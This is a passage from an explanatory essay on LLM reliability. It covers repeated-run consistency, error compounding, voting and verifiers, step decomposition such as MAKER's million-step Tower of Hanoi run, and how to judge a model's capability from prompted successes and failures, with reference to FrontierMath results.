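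The researchers first rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring program would check, while trying not to reveal how to do the task. As with the flawed SWE-bench problems, a scoring program may accept only one reading of a vague request. With the clearer instructions, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent, and the share of tasks it solved all three times rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. That share rose from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude and from 35.7 to 38.2 percent for Kimi.

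Two rounds of plan refinement followed. After the first three runs, a language model compared the successful and failed attempts at a task and wrote a plan for the next three. After those runs, it revised the plan. The program that wrote the feedback had access to the true outcome of each attempt. The last column of the table shows the net change from the start in the number of tasks solved in all three runs.

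| Model | Round | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Net change in tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Start | 68.1% | 57.6% | |
| | 1 | 71.0% | 61.8% | +15 |
| | 2 | 72.5% | 65.1% | +27* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Start | 73.1% | 67.3% | |
| | 1 | 71.3% | 63.2% | −15* |
| | 2 | 73.0% | 66.2% | −4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Start | 55.5% | 38.2% | |
| | 1 | 56.7% | 43.5% | +19* |
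| | 2 | 56.3% | 42.4% | +15 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change on McNemar's test. If *b* tasks become solved every time and *c* tasks stop being so, the test calculates

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. This explains why a net change of 15 was significant for Claude but not for GPT-5 in the first round. GPT-5's result fell below 3.84, so at least 59 tasks must have changed status, including at least 37 gains. Although its total improved, GPT-5 stopped solving at least 22 tasks dependably.

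A second test compared the number of successes on each task, so it could detect a change from one success to two. GPT-5 improved significantly on it in both rounds. After two rounds, the gap between its average success rate and the share of tasks it always solved had narrowed from 10.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

Claude did worse after the first round and was roughly back where it started after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often solves tasks by writing code, and that the feedback program missed changes the code made out of view, but they didn't test this. Ordinary variation probably caused some of the losses too, because only tasks Claude had already solved three times could drop out of the group it always solved, and the researchers gave no feedback on those tasks.

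GPT-5's gains apply to tasks the agent had already attempted, because the researchers scored each plan on further runs of the same task it came from. Such plans suit someone who wants a computer to repeat a task, such as preparing a monthly report. The experiment doesn't measure whether the plans would help with a new task. That would require testing them on held-out tasks.

The researchers also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens explained the failures by running three smaller open models at temperature 0, with arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. With these settings, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Each model still solved fewer tasks in all three runs than it solved in an average run. A deterministic model can still behave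 differently when the screen differs slightly between runs.

Cosmetic differences on the screen can make a model less reliable. When researchers changed the desktop's appearance between runs but kept the task the same, the share of tasks Claude solved all three times fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and Kimi's hardly changed.

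## Why do the last errors persist, and what removes them?

A model can get almost every step of a long task right and still fail the task often, because one wrong step is usually enough to spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through *t* steps without a mistake is

$$p^{t}.$$

Taelin's twelve-symbol A::B rows take about 6 steps on average and 36 at most. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model would solve a 6-step row 94 percent of the time and a 36-step row 70 percent of the time. To solve 36-step rows 99 percent of the time, it would need about 99.97 percent accuracy per step, or one mistake in roughly 3,600 steps instead of one in 100.

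Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would barely show this improvement, even though it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never repairs a mistake.

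### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. Its accuracy must therefore have averaged about 95 percent per turn or less, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

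The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its text, and after many errors, another error is likely.

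Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns helped, while telling them to check their answers solved only part of the problem.

Earlier mistakes raise the later error rate. When the researchers prompted models to write out their steps, accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. The Qwen3 models that avoided this effect had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, not just from a prompt. Even so, the reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's study lost accuracy in conversation. Their earlier answers contained guesses about details the user hadn't supplied yet, and such guesses may be harder to ignore than a wrong sum.

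### Which errors can a new prompt fix?

Failures that look alike in a score can have different causes, and only some of them depend on the wording.

| Cause | Example | Does rewording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The request says "Friday" and two Fridays are possible | Yes, by giving the date |
| Wrong format | A full sentence where a program expects one word | Yes, by specifying the format |
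| Missing method | The model guesses a puzzle's final row at a glance | Yes, if the person knows a method |
| Too little computation | The model has to give a long product with no room for steps | Sometimes, by letting it write the steps |
| Missing knowledge | The answer is in a document the model never received | No, it needs the document |
| Random slip | The model miscopies one symbol in 500 steps | Rarely |

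*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer that sorts failures by cause before it changes anything. Of the 38 GPT-4.1 Mini failures it sorted on HotpotQA questions, 13 were answers that were nearly right but too wordy to match the answer key, 8 were cases where the model declined to answer, and 17 were wrong answers. An instruction to answer briefly raised the validation score from 39 to 66 percent, and a rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70 percent.

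FAPO then attributed most of the remaining failures to the document search, so more prompt edits were unlikely to help. The rule about always answering may also suit the test better than real use. The test gives no credit for declining, so a guess can only raise the score, but a customer may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

Supplying a missing method can make a model succeed more often. *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25 versions of one programming problem, which differed in wording and background story but required the same solution. The average success rate was 60 percent without help, 68 percent with a one-sentence hint and 87 percent with a step-by-step guide.

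The guide removed about two thirds of the failures. The model still failed 13 percent of the time when given the whole method, so those failures can't come from not knowing what to do. Wording also mattered, since some versions without a hint succeeded more often than others with one.

Errors from too little computation are easiest to see when a model has to answer at once. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many words' values they could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models may do better, but even at that rate, an error becomes likely over a long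 enough task.

### Taking a vote

Random slips differ from run to run, so running the model several times and taking the most common answer should remove many of them. If each of three independent runs is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.729+0.243=97.2\%.$$

The calculation assumes that the runs fail independently. If all three runs fail on exactly the same cases, voting leaves the success rate at 90 percent. Real errors are usually a mixture of shared and independent ones. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong answer on 5 percent of cases and makes independent errors on the rest, so that a single run still succeeds 90 percent of the time. A vote of three then succeeds 94.2 percent of the time, and no number of extra votes can raise the rate above 95 percent.

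Voting can reduce accuracy. If a model is right on only 40 percent of runs and its wrong runs all give the same answer, a majority vote of three runs is right 35 percent of the time.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that repeated runs help less on real problems than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, had an average success rate of 27 percent per run across 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten runs would produce at least one correct answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of runs, at least one answer was correct on 98 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43 percent.

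Asking different models has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that splitting the runs between Llama and Google's Gemma-7B would add 5 percentage points if the two failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the vote's whole shortfall, because a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can also score below the strongest model.

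The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed.

Voting also works better after every step than on finished answers. In the 36-step row, with 99 percent accuracy per step, a single run succeeds 70 percent of the time. If three runs each solve the whole row and at least two have to be right, the success rate rises to 78 percent. If the three runs vote after every step instead, each step succeeds 99.97 percent of the time and the whole row 98.9 percent of the time, with the same number of model steps. Voting after every step removes a slip before the next step can build on it, whereas a vote on finished answers succeeds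 only if at least two runs have no slip at all. This probably helps explain why Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from a majority vote on finished sums.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting at every step to the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the best models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more.

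The researchers' system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. It handled each move as follows:

1. A new run receives the rules, the method, the previous move and the current position. It returns one move and the resulting position.
2. A program discards the reply if it exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. The program collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
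4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

No run ever receives the text of earlier runs, so old mistakes in reasoning can't pile up in the prompt. If the required lead is *k* votes and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins a step with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

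| Required lead | 20 disks solved at 99% per reply | 20 disks solved at 99.9% per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | almost 100% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99 or 999, so the lead needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. But the method works only if a correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one at every step, and a few steps that don't meet this condition would ruin the result.

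MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Discarding overlong and malformed replies helped mainly with the hardest steps. About 1 in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model counted three legal moves where the method should have left only one, then went over the same options until it ran out of space. Many developers repair the format of malformed replies, but this left more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong than discarding those replies did.

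One move took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg with the top disk last, but showed this order only through an example. In two sample replies, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one and made the same illegal move. The two replies then put the moved disk at opposite ends of the list, so the program counted them as different answers. If all such replies had agreed, the correct answer would have had a smaller lead. Stating the order in the prompt might have prevented the mistake, so a clear prompt still matters when voting is used.

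The main objection to the result is that the prompt supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move and make the only other legal move in between. The model never had to discover this strategy or decide how to split up the task. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They add that models usually suggest the same strategy when the prompt doesn't include one. They also acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but reply that solving it was not their goal.

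One perfect run is also limited evidence of reliability. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only whole-puzzle success rates below 5 percent. The case for a much higher rate depends on the formula and on the assumption that replies fail independently. A preliminary test supports that assumption. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step failed both times.

A smaller experiment partly answers the objection about the supplied method. The researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones itself and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit test problems and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. It is unknown whether a model could split an insurance claim or a legal question as cleanly.

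### Checking answers and trying again

Voting gives the correct answer only if that answer is the most common one. A verifier (a program, model or person that checks answers) can pick out a correct answer that appears once in a hundred runs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used a verifier on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. GPT-4o wrote thousands of small programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt kept those that reproduced all the examples. This solved about half of the public test puzzles, far more than GPT-4o solved by answering directly.

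The examples in such a puzzle are an imperfect verifier, because a program can reproduce all of them and still be wrong about the next grid. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. On each try, the chance of a correct, accepted answer is *p*, and the chance of a wrong, accepted answer is (1 − *p*)*f*. Someone who retries until the verifier accepts an answer ends up with a correct one with probability

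$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, 91 percent of accepted answers are right. More retries make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't change that share. The person gets a correct answer 83 percent of the time with at most three tries, and 89 percent with at most five. Even unlimited tries can't raise this above 91 percent.

The same verifier accepts many more wrong answers on hard tasks, because the model usually gets those tasks wrong.

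| Success rate of one run | Accepted answers that are right, *f* = 10% | Accepted answers that are right, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |

Programmers often use tests as the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then checked the result with a much larger set. Passing programs by weaker models were more often wrong. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

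Iyengar's results are compatible with this, but they measure the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. On the same kind of problems, Iyengar's tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so tests miss more of them, but it makes far fewer. If the weak model were right 5 percent of the time and the strong one 85 percent, 78 percent of the weak model's accepted programs and 95 percent of the strong model's would be correct. A developer who switches to a better model should still measure the verifier again, because *f* is likely to rise.

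When no tests exist, people often have another language model judge the answers. Iyengar examined eight such judges on mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93 percent of the correct answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a task that a model gets right half the time, about 65 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

Asking more judges didn't help there. With a majority of nine judgments, the share of wrong answers accepted rose slightly, to 53 percent, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges disagreed more usefully, using nine judgments instead of one raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. A developer can find out which case applies by having the judges grade a few dozen answers known to be right or wrong.

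Verifiers also reject correct work. In one test, an agent fixed 32.5 percent of software bugs in a single attempt. The figure fell to 25.1 percent when the system submitted only fixes that a model judge rated at least 50 percent likely to be right, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Such a filter makes sense when a wrong fix does more harm than no fix, or when the agent can try again.

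A few fields have verifiers with *f* close to zero. A proof checker accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows, so a model can retry until a proof passes. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

### Changing the steps around the model

When the model lacks information or has to follow an exact format, a developer can change what happens before and after the model runs. FAPO automates this by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a system of several steps, inspect what each step produced, and propose a change. It tries prompt edits first, and changes the system's structure only when those edits stop helping and the failures point to a particular step.

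Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA, which edits only prompts, on six sets of tasks, starting both from the same system. FAPO changed the system's structure on two. On HoVer, where the system must find evidence for a claim, the evidence often never reached the model, so FAPO added one or two rounds of document search and sent several queries at once. On IFBench, which tests exact rules for the output, it added ordinary code that enforces the rules after the model has answered. The table shows average scores over three searches.

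| Task | Task model | Start | GEPA | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 Mini | 43.9 | 59.7 | 84.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.7 | 54.8 | 93.7 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 24.5 | 48.4 | 86.1 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 34.7 | 42.5 | 62.3 |

These gains are much larger than GEPA's, but GEPA was not allowed to change the structure. The results show the value of changing it, not that FAPO writes better prompts. On the four sets where FAPO also edited only prompts, it scored higher than GEPA in 9 of 12 comparisons, but lower on the AIME mathematics problems with all three models.

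FAPO's results also varied a good deal. Gemma's IFBench score had a standard deviation of 29 points over the three searches, and the researchers attribute such variation to whether a search happened to find a useful structural change. Another limitation is that IFBench checks whether an answer obeys the rules, so code that forces it to obey will raise the score even if the answer becomes less useful.

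### Writing a program once

For a task with exact rules, the model can write a program once and leave all the steps to the computer. This short Python program solves A::B rows of any length:

```python
def solve(row):
    i = 0
    while i < len(row) - 1:
        a, b = row[i], row[i + 1]
        if a[1] == "#" and b[0] == "#":
            row[i:i + 2] = [] if a[0] == b[1] else [b, a]
            i = max(i - 1, 0)
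        else:
            i += 1
    return row
```

It goes through the row from left to right and applies the puzzle's rules to each facing pair. After every change it moves back one place, because the change may have created a new facing pair.

A model that works through 1,000 rows itself, with 36 steps per row and 99 percent accuracy per step, would get about 300 rows wrong. If the model instead writes a program to process the rows, it has to succeed only once. A correct program will get every row right, barring a hardware fault, however many steps each row takes.

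The remaining uncertainty is whether the program is right. If the model had left out the line that moves back one place, the program would continue from the same position. It would still solve `A# #A`, but it would turn `A# A# #A #A` into `A# #A` and stop too early. It would make that mistake on every row of that kind, which makes the error easier to find than an occasional one. Code that isn't entirely right also tends to fail many cases, so a few dozen varied tests would probably expose the error. Errors that affect only rare inputs can survive testing, as they did in the programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set.

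The program can also do what the model understood but not what the person wanted. If the request says to remove duplicate customers, the model has to decide whether two records with the same name and different addresses are duplicates. Tests that the same model writes may repeat its misunderstanding, so the person who knows the intended answer should supply some of the test cases.

Many tasks have rules that no one can write down completely. A program can add up the amounts on a thousand invoices, but a model may first have to read each amount from a scanned page, and each reading is another run that can fail. Sinha and colleagues similarly point out that a model that leaves the calculation to a program still has to choose the right program and give it the right input. A developer can keep the model's part small and check its output where possible, for instance by having the program compare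 the sum of the items with the total printed on the invoice.

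## What does success or failure after much prompting say about the model's abilities?

Suppose a model fails a task forty times and succeeds after one more change to the prompt. Some people may conclude that the model had the ability all along and the earlier prompts were bad. Others may conclude that a model that failed forty times can't really do the task, or that the person who kept correcting it did the hard part. Each view has serious defenders, and the choice between them matters most when the task is dangerous.

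### Can one success prove an ability?

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3 in 2020, argued that samples of a model's output can prove that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. A model rarely answers a hard question correctly by accident, but it can fail for many reasons. He compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. On this view, a critic who reports a failure has to consider whether another prompt would have worked.

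Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, tried many questions in AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3, to find ones GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score above 70 percent.

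Sampling settings can hide an ability too. The forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that GPT-3 may keep giving a wrong answer at temperature 0, yet get the question right almost every time if the user samples several answers at a higher temperature and ranks them.

One success is stronger evidence of ability when luck is less likely to have produced it. The pass@k formula gives the probability of at least one lucky success in *k* tries if *p* is the chance that a random guess is right. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1 percent chance. A correct answer on the first try is therefore good evidence of ability, but one correct answer in 1,000 tries is not, because guessing would produce at least one 63 percent of the time. Guessing is far less likely to produce a long program that passes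 a strict check, so a single success there can be convincing even after many failures.

### Does an ability have to be dependable?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores the prompt and picks every token at random. Any text has some chance of appearing, so UNIFORM could answer any question correctly once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can do mathematics, even if it got an answer right by luck. Harding and Sharadin therefore hold that more reliable success is stronger evidence of an ability, and that one hand-picked example is weak evidence.

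They don't count every failure against the model, though. In their comparison, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may still get one wrong in a badly lit room. The prompt and the temperature are like the lighting, because changing them can improve the results without changing what the model can do.

Their definition combines both ideas. A model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across a suitable range of cases whenever it "tries". They don't claim that models have intentions. An answer counts as an attempt at addition if adding the numbers is the best explanation of that answer, and they suggest two changes to the prompt to test this:

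- Replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 34. A model that is adding should change its answer.
- Replace "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that is adding should keep its answer.

A model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right. But it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin discard answers that aren't attempts before they judge reliability. This means that a model can have an ability in their sense and still disappoint its users, since

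$$\text{success rate}=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

If a model attempts the task in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds in 57 of those 60, it succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts, but a user gets a correct answer only 57 percent of the time. A new prompt can close much of that gap by getting the model to attempt the task more often, as when a prompt made Claude Haiku return JSON instead of prose. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of cases, because the few remaining answers are weak evidence.

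*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses thresholds on the success rate. It treats a task as practically impossible for a model if the rate is below a tiny threshold *ε*, and as a stable capability rather than lucky guessing if the rate is at least *δ*. Tasks between the two thresholds give highly variable results. The definition is clear, but *δ* can be any value above 0 and up to 1, and no single value suits every purpose. Harding and Sharadin similarly note that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, any success at all may be a concern.

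Branwen and the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because both sides let the tester look for the best prompt. They disagree about a model that succeeds once in forty runs with every known prompt. Reporting that model's success rate and the prompt used is more informative than a yes or no answer about its ability.

### Could the person be supplying the answer?

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that when a person keeps prompting a model until it produces a correct plan, the model may only be guessing. The person, who can tell whether a plan is correct, steers the model and decides when to stop. In that case, he says, the credit belongs to the person. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that the horse was responding to small, unintended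 movements by people who knew the answer.

When a model succeeds after repeated prompting, Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, would want to know whether a person or a program wrote the follow-up prompts, who certified the final answer, and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or only urged the model to try again. A user who rules out wrong options for a model that is guessing among four choices adds knowledge without meaning to.

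People also improve the results by choosing among finished answers. Branwen estimated that he had to read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only three to five by its successor, GPT-3. The difference is evidence that GPT-3 was better, but some of the quality of the published poems came from his selection.

Kambhampati also makes the broader claim that language models retrieve approximate versions of what was in their training data and don't reason. His group gave GPT-4 planning problems about stacking blocks, and about 30 percent of its plans were correct. When the researchers changed the names of the objects and actions, its performance fell sharply, although the change didn't affect ordinary planning programs. The logic of the problems stayed the same, so GPT-4 must have relied heavily on familiar words.

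The result doesn't prove that GPT-4 did no planning, because people also find a problem harder when every word in it is strange. The result also predates models trained to reason at length, so it isn't evidence about them. But anyone can repeat the test on a newer model, and renaming is a good example of the harmless changes that Harding and Sharadin recommend.

Kambhampati recommends that a verifier program check each plan and write the follow-up prompts, so that people don't steer the model. He gives models credit for generating ideas but objects to calling the result the model's own planning.

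### How much of the solution was in the prompt?

The same correct answer can be evidence of different abilities, depending on what the person wrote.

| The prompt contains | What a correct answer is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Only the task | The model found a method and carried it out, or remembered the answer |
| A method, shown on other cases | The model can carry out that method |
| Corrections from someone who knows the answer | Very little, until the model succeeds on new cases |
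| The answer | The model can copy |

In a clear case of supplying a method, Jojic and colleagues programmed GPT-3 with long, rigid prompts. One prompt showed how to sort a list by swapping neighbors, but never worked through a whole example. It contained the first three steps for the list 2, 3, 1, 5, broke off mid-sentence, and then gave six single steps from other lists. GPT-3 still sorted new lists and stopped at the right point. Since the prompt contained the procedure but not the answer, the model did the sorting itself.

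Testing new cases can separate an ability from a prompt that happens to fit one case, but only if a shortcut would fail on the new cases. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the first sentence. That rule would accept "The student thanked the teacher" as following from "The teacher thanked the student". More questions of the usual kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, but researchers exposed it by writing examples on which the shortcuts give wrong answers.

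A tester can look for memorized answers by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has and hasn't seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems run by the research organization Epoch AI, and has access to many of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI had and 55 percent of the 20 it didn't have. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Memorized solutions therefore don't seem to explain the model's score, though there were too few withheld problems to rule out a modest effect.

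### A problem that nobody had solved

The Clever Hans objection is weakest when no person knows the answer. Epoch AI collects research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to its *FrontierMath* announcement, the collection includes only problems whose proposed solutions a program can check.

One of them concerns hypergraphs, which consist of points and groups of points. For any selection of groups, we can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. The goal is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, so that this count never exceeds *n* for any selection. For *n* = 2, points 1, 2 and 3 with the groups {1,2} and {1,3} meet these conditions. Selecting one group gives a count of two, and selecting both also gives two, because point 1 lies in both groups and isn't counted.

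The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had a construction with *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and

$$k_n=\lfloor n/2\rfloor+k_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}+k_{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The half brackets mean rounding down. The formula gives 43 points for *n* = 15. A solution had to beat this construction by a constant factor and already do so at *n* = 15, where it needed at least 44 points.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution, using GPT-5.4 Pro, and that Geby Jaff got one shortly afterward. Brian, who had tried the problem several times since 2019, confirmed the first solution. He said that he had wondered about the same approach but that it had seemed hard to work out. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* has since put the model's lower bound into a form that a proof checker can verify.

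A reader of Epoch's announcement called GPT-5.4 Pro's solution "Clever Hans territory", because people had found the sequence of prompts that led to it. The prompters couldn't have steered the model toward an answer they already knew, because nobody knew one, but they could have suggested ideas or noticed which line of work looked promising. Epoch published the full conversation, so anyone can check how much the prompters contributed.

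Epoch AI's later runs are better evidence because every model received the same prompt. Epoch's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* shows that this prompt defined the problem, gave the known formula and specified the program the model had to write, but contained no method for improving on the formula. Each model had four runs. The intervals in the table use the exact Clopper-Pearson method.

| Model | Successes in four runs | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
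|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 7–93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 7–93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1–81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0–60% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 | 0–60% |

The five successes show that three models could solve the problem without a person guiding them, and a construction that passes the check is unlikely to be the result of luck. But we can infer almost nothing about the models' success rates from these successes. A model that solves the problem half the time would have only a 6 percent chance of solving it in four runs out of four.

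The zeros are equally weak evidence about any one of the older models, since a model with a 30 percent success rate would fail all four runs 24 percent of the time. They are stronger evidence when taken together, because if all 24 runs had the same chance of success, all five successes would fall among the three newer models less than 2 percent of the time. This figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Epoch named those three models after they had succeeded.

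Epoch didn't check whether the models in the later runs could also write a self-contained proof of the general result. In July 2026 it removed the problem from the benchmark because it had decided the problem wasn't notable enough, regardless of the solution's merits. The solution is therefore good evidence that a model can do some original mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can solve the problems mathematicians care about most.

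Famous solutions also come from a large and uncounted number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that such demonstrations are not a systematic study. They chose 68 open problems from a well-known list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each model $300 per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, scored 3 percent, or about two problems. A model can therefore solve problems that mathematicians had not solved and still fail on nearly all the problems in a fixed set.

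### When does failure become evidence of inability?

Branwen's rule is too strong if it means that failures never count. Suppose a model either has an ability or lacks it, and a model that lacks it never succeeds. Let *e* be the probability that the tester's methods can bring out the ability if it exists, and *p* the success rate when they can. A capable model then fails all *n* runs with probability

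$$(1-e)+e(1-p)^n.$$

If the tester initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has the ability, and *e* is 70 percent and *p* is 20 percent, thirty failures lower that chance to 23 percent. More runs with the same methods would hardly change it, because the term 1 − *e* doesn't depend on *n*. If better methods raised *e* to 95 percent, thirty failures would lower the chance to 5 percent. After a long series of failures, the tester therefore usually learns more from trying a different method than from another run.

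Branwen considered whether a model was incapable of a task only after ruling out a bad prompt, a context window that was too small, text that split into tokens in an unhelpful way, and random sampling that had spoiled a good answer. Taelin skipped some of these checks when he took early failures on the A::B puzzle as proof of a permanent limit.

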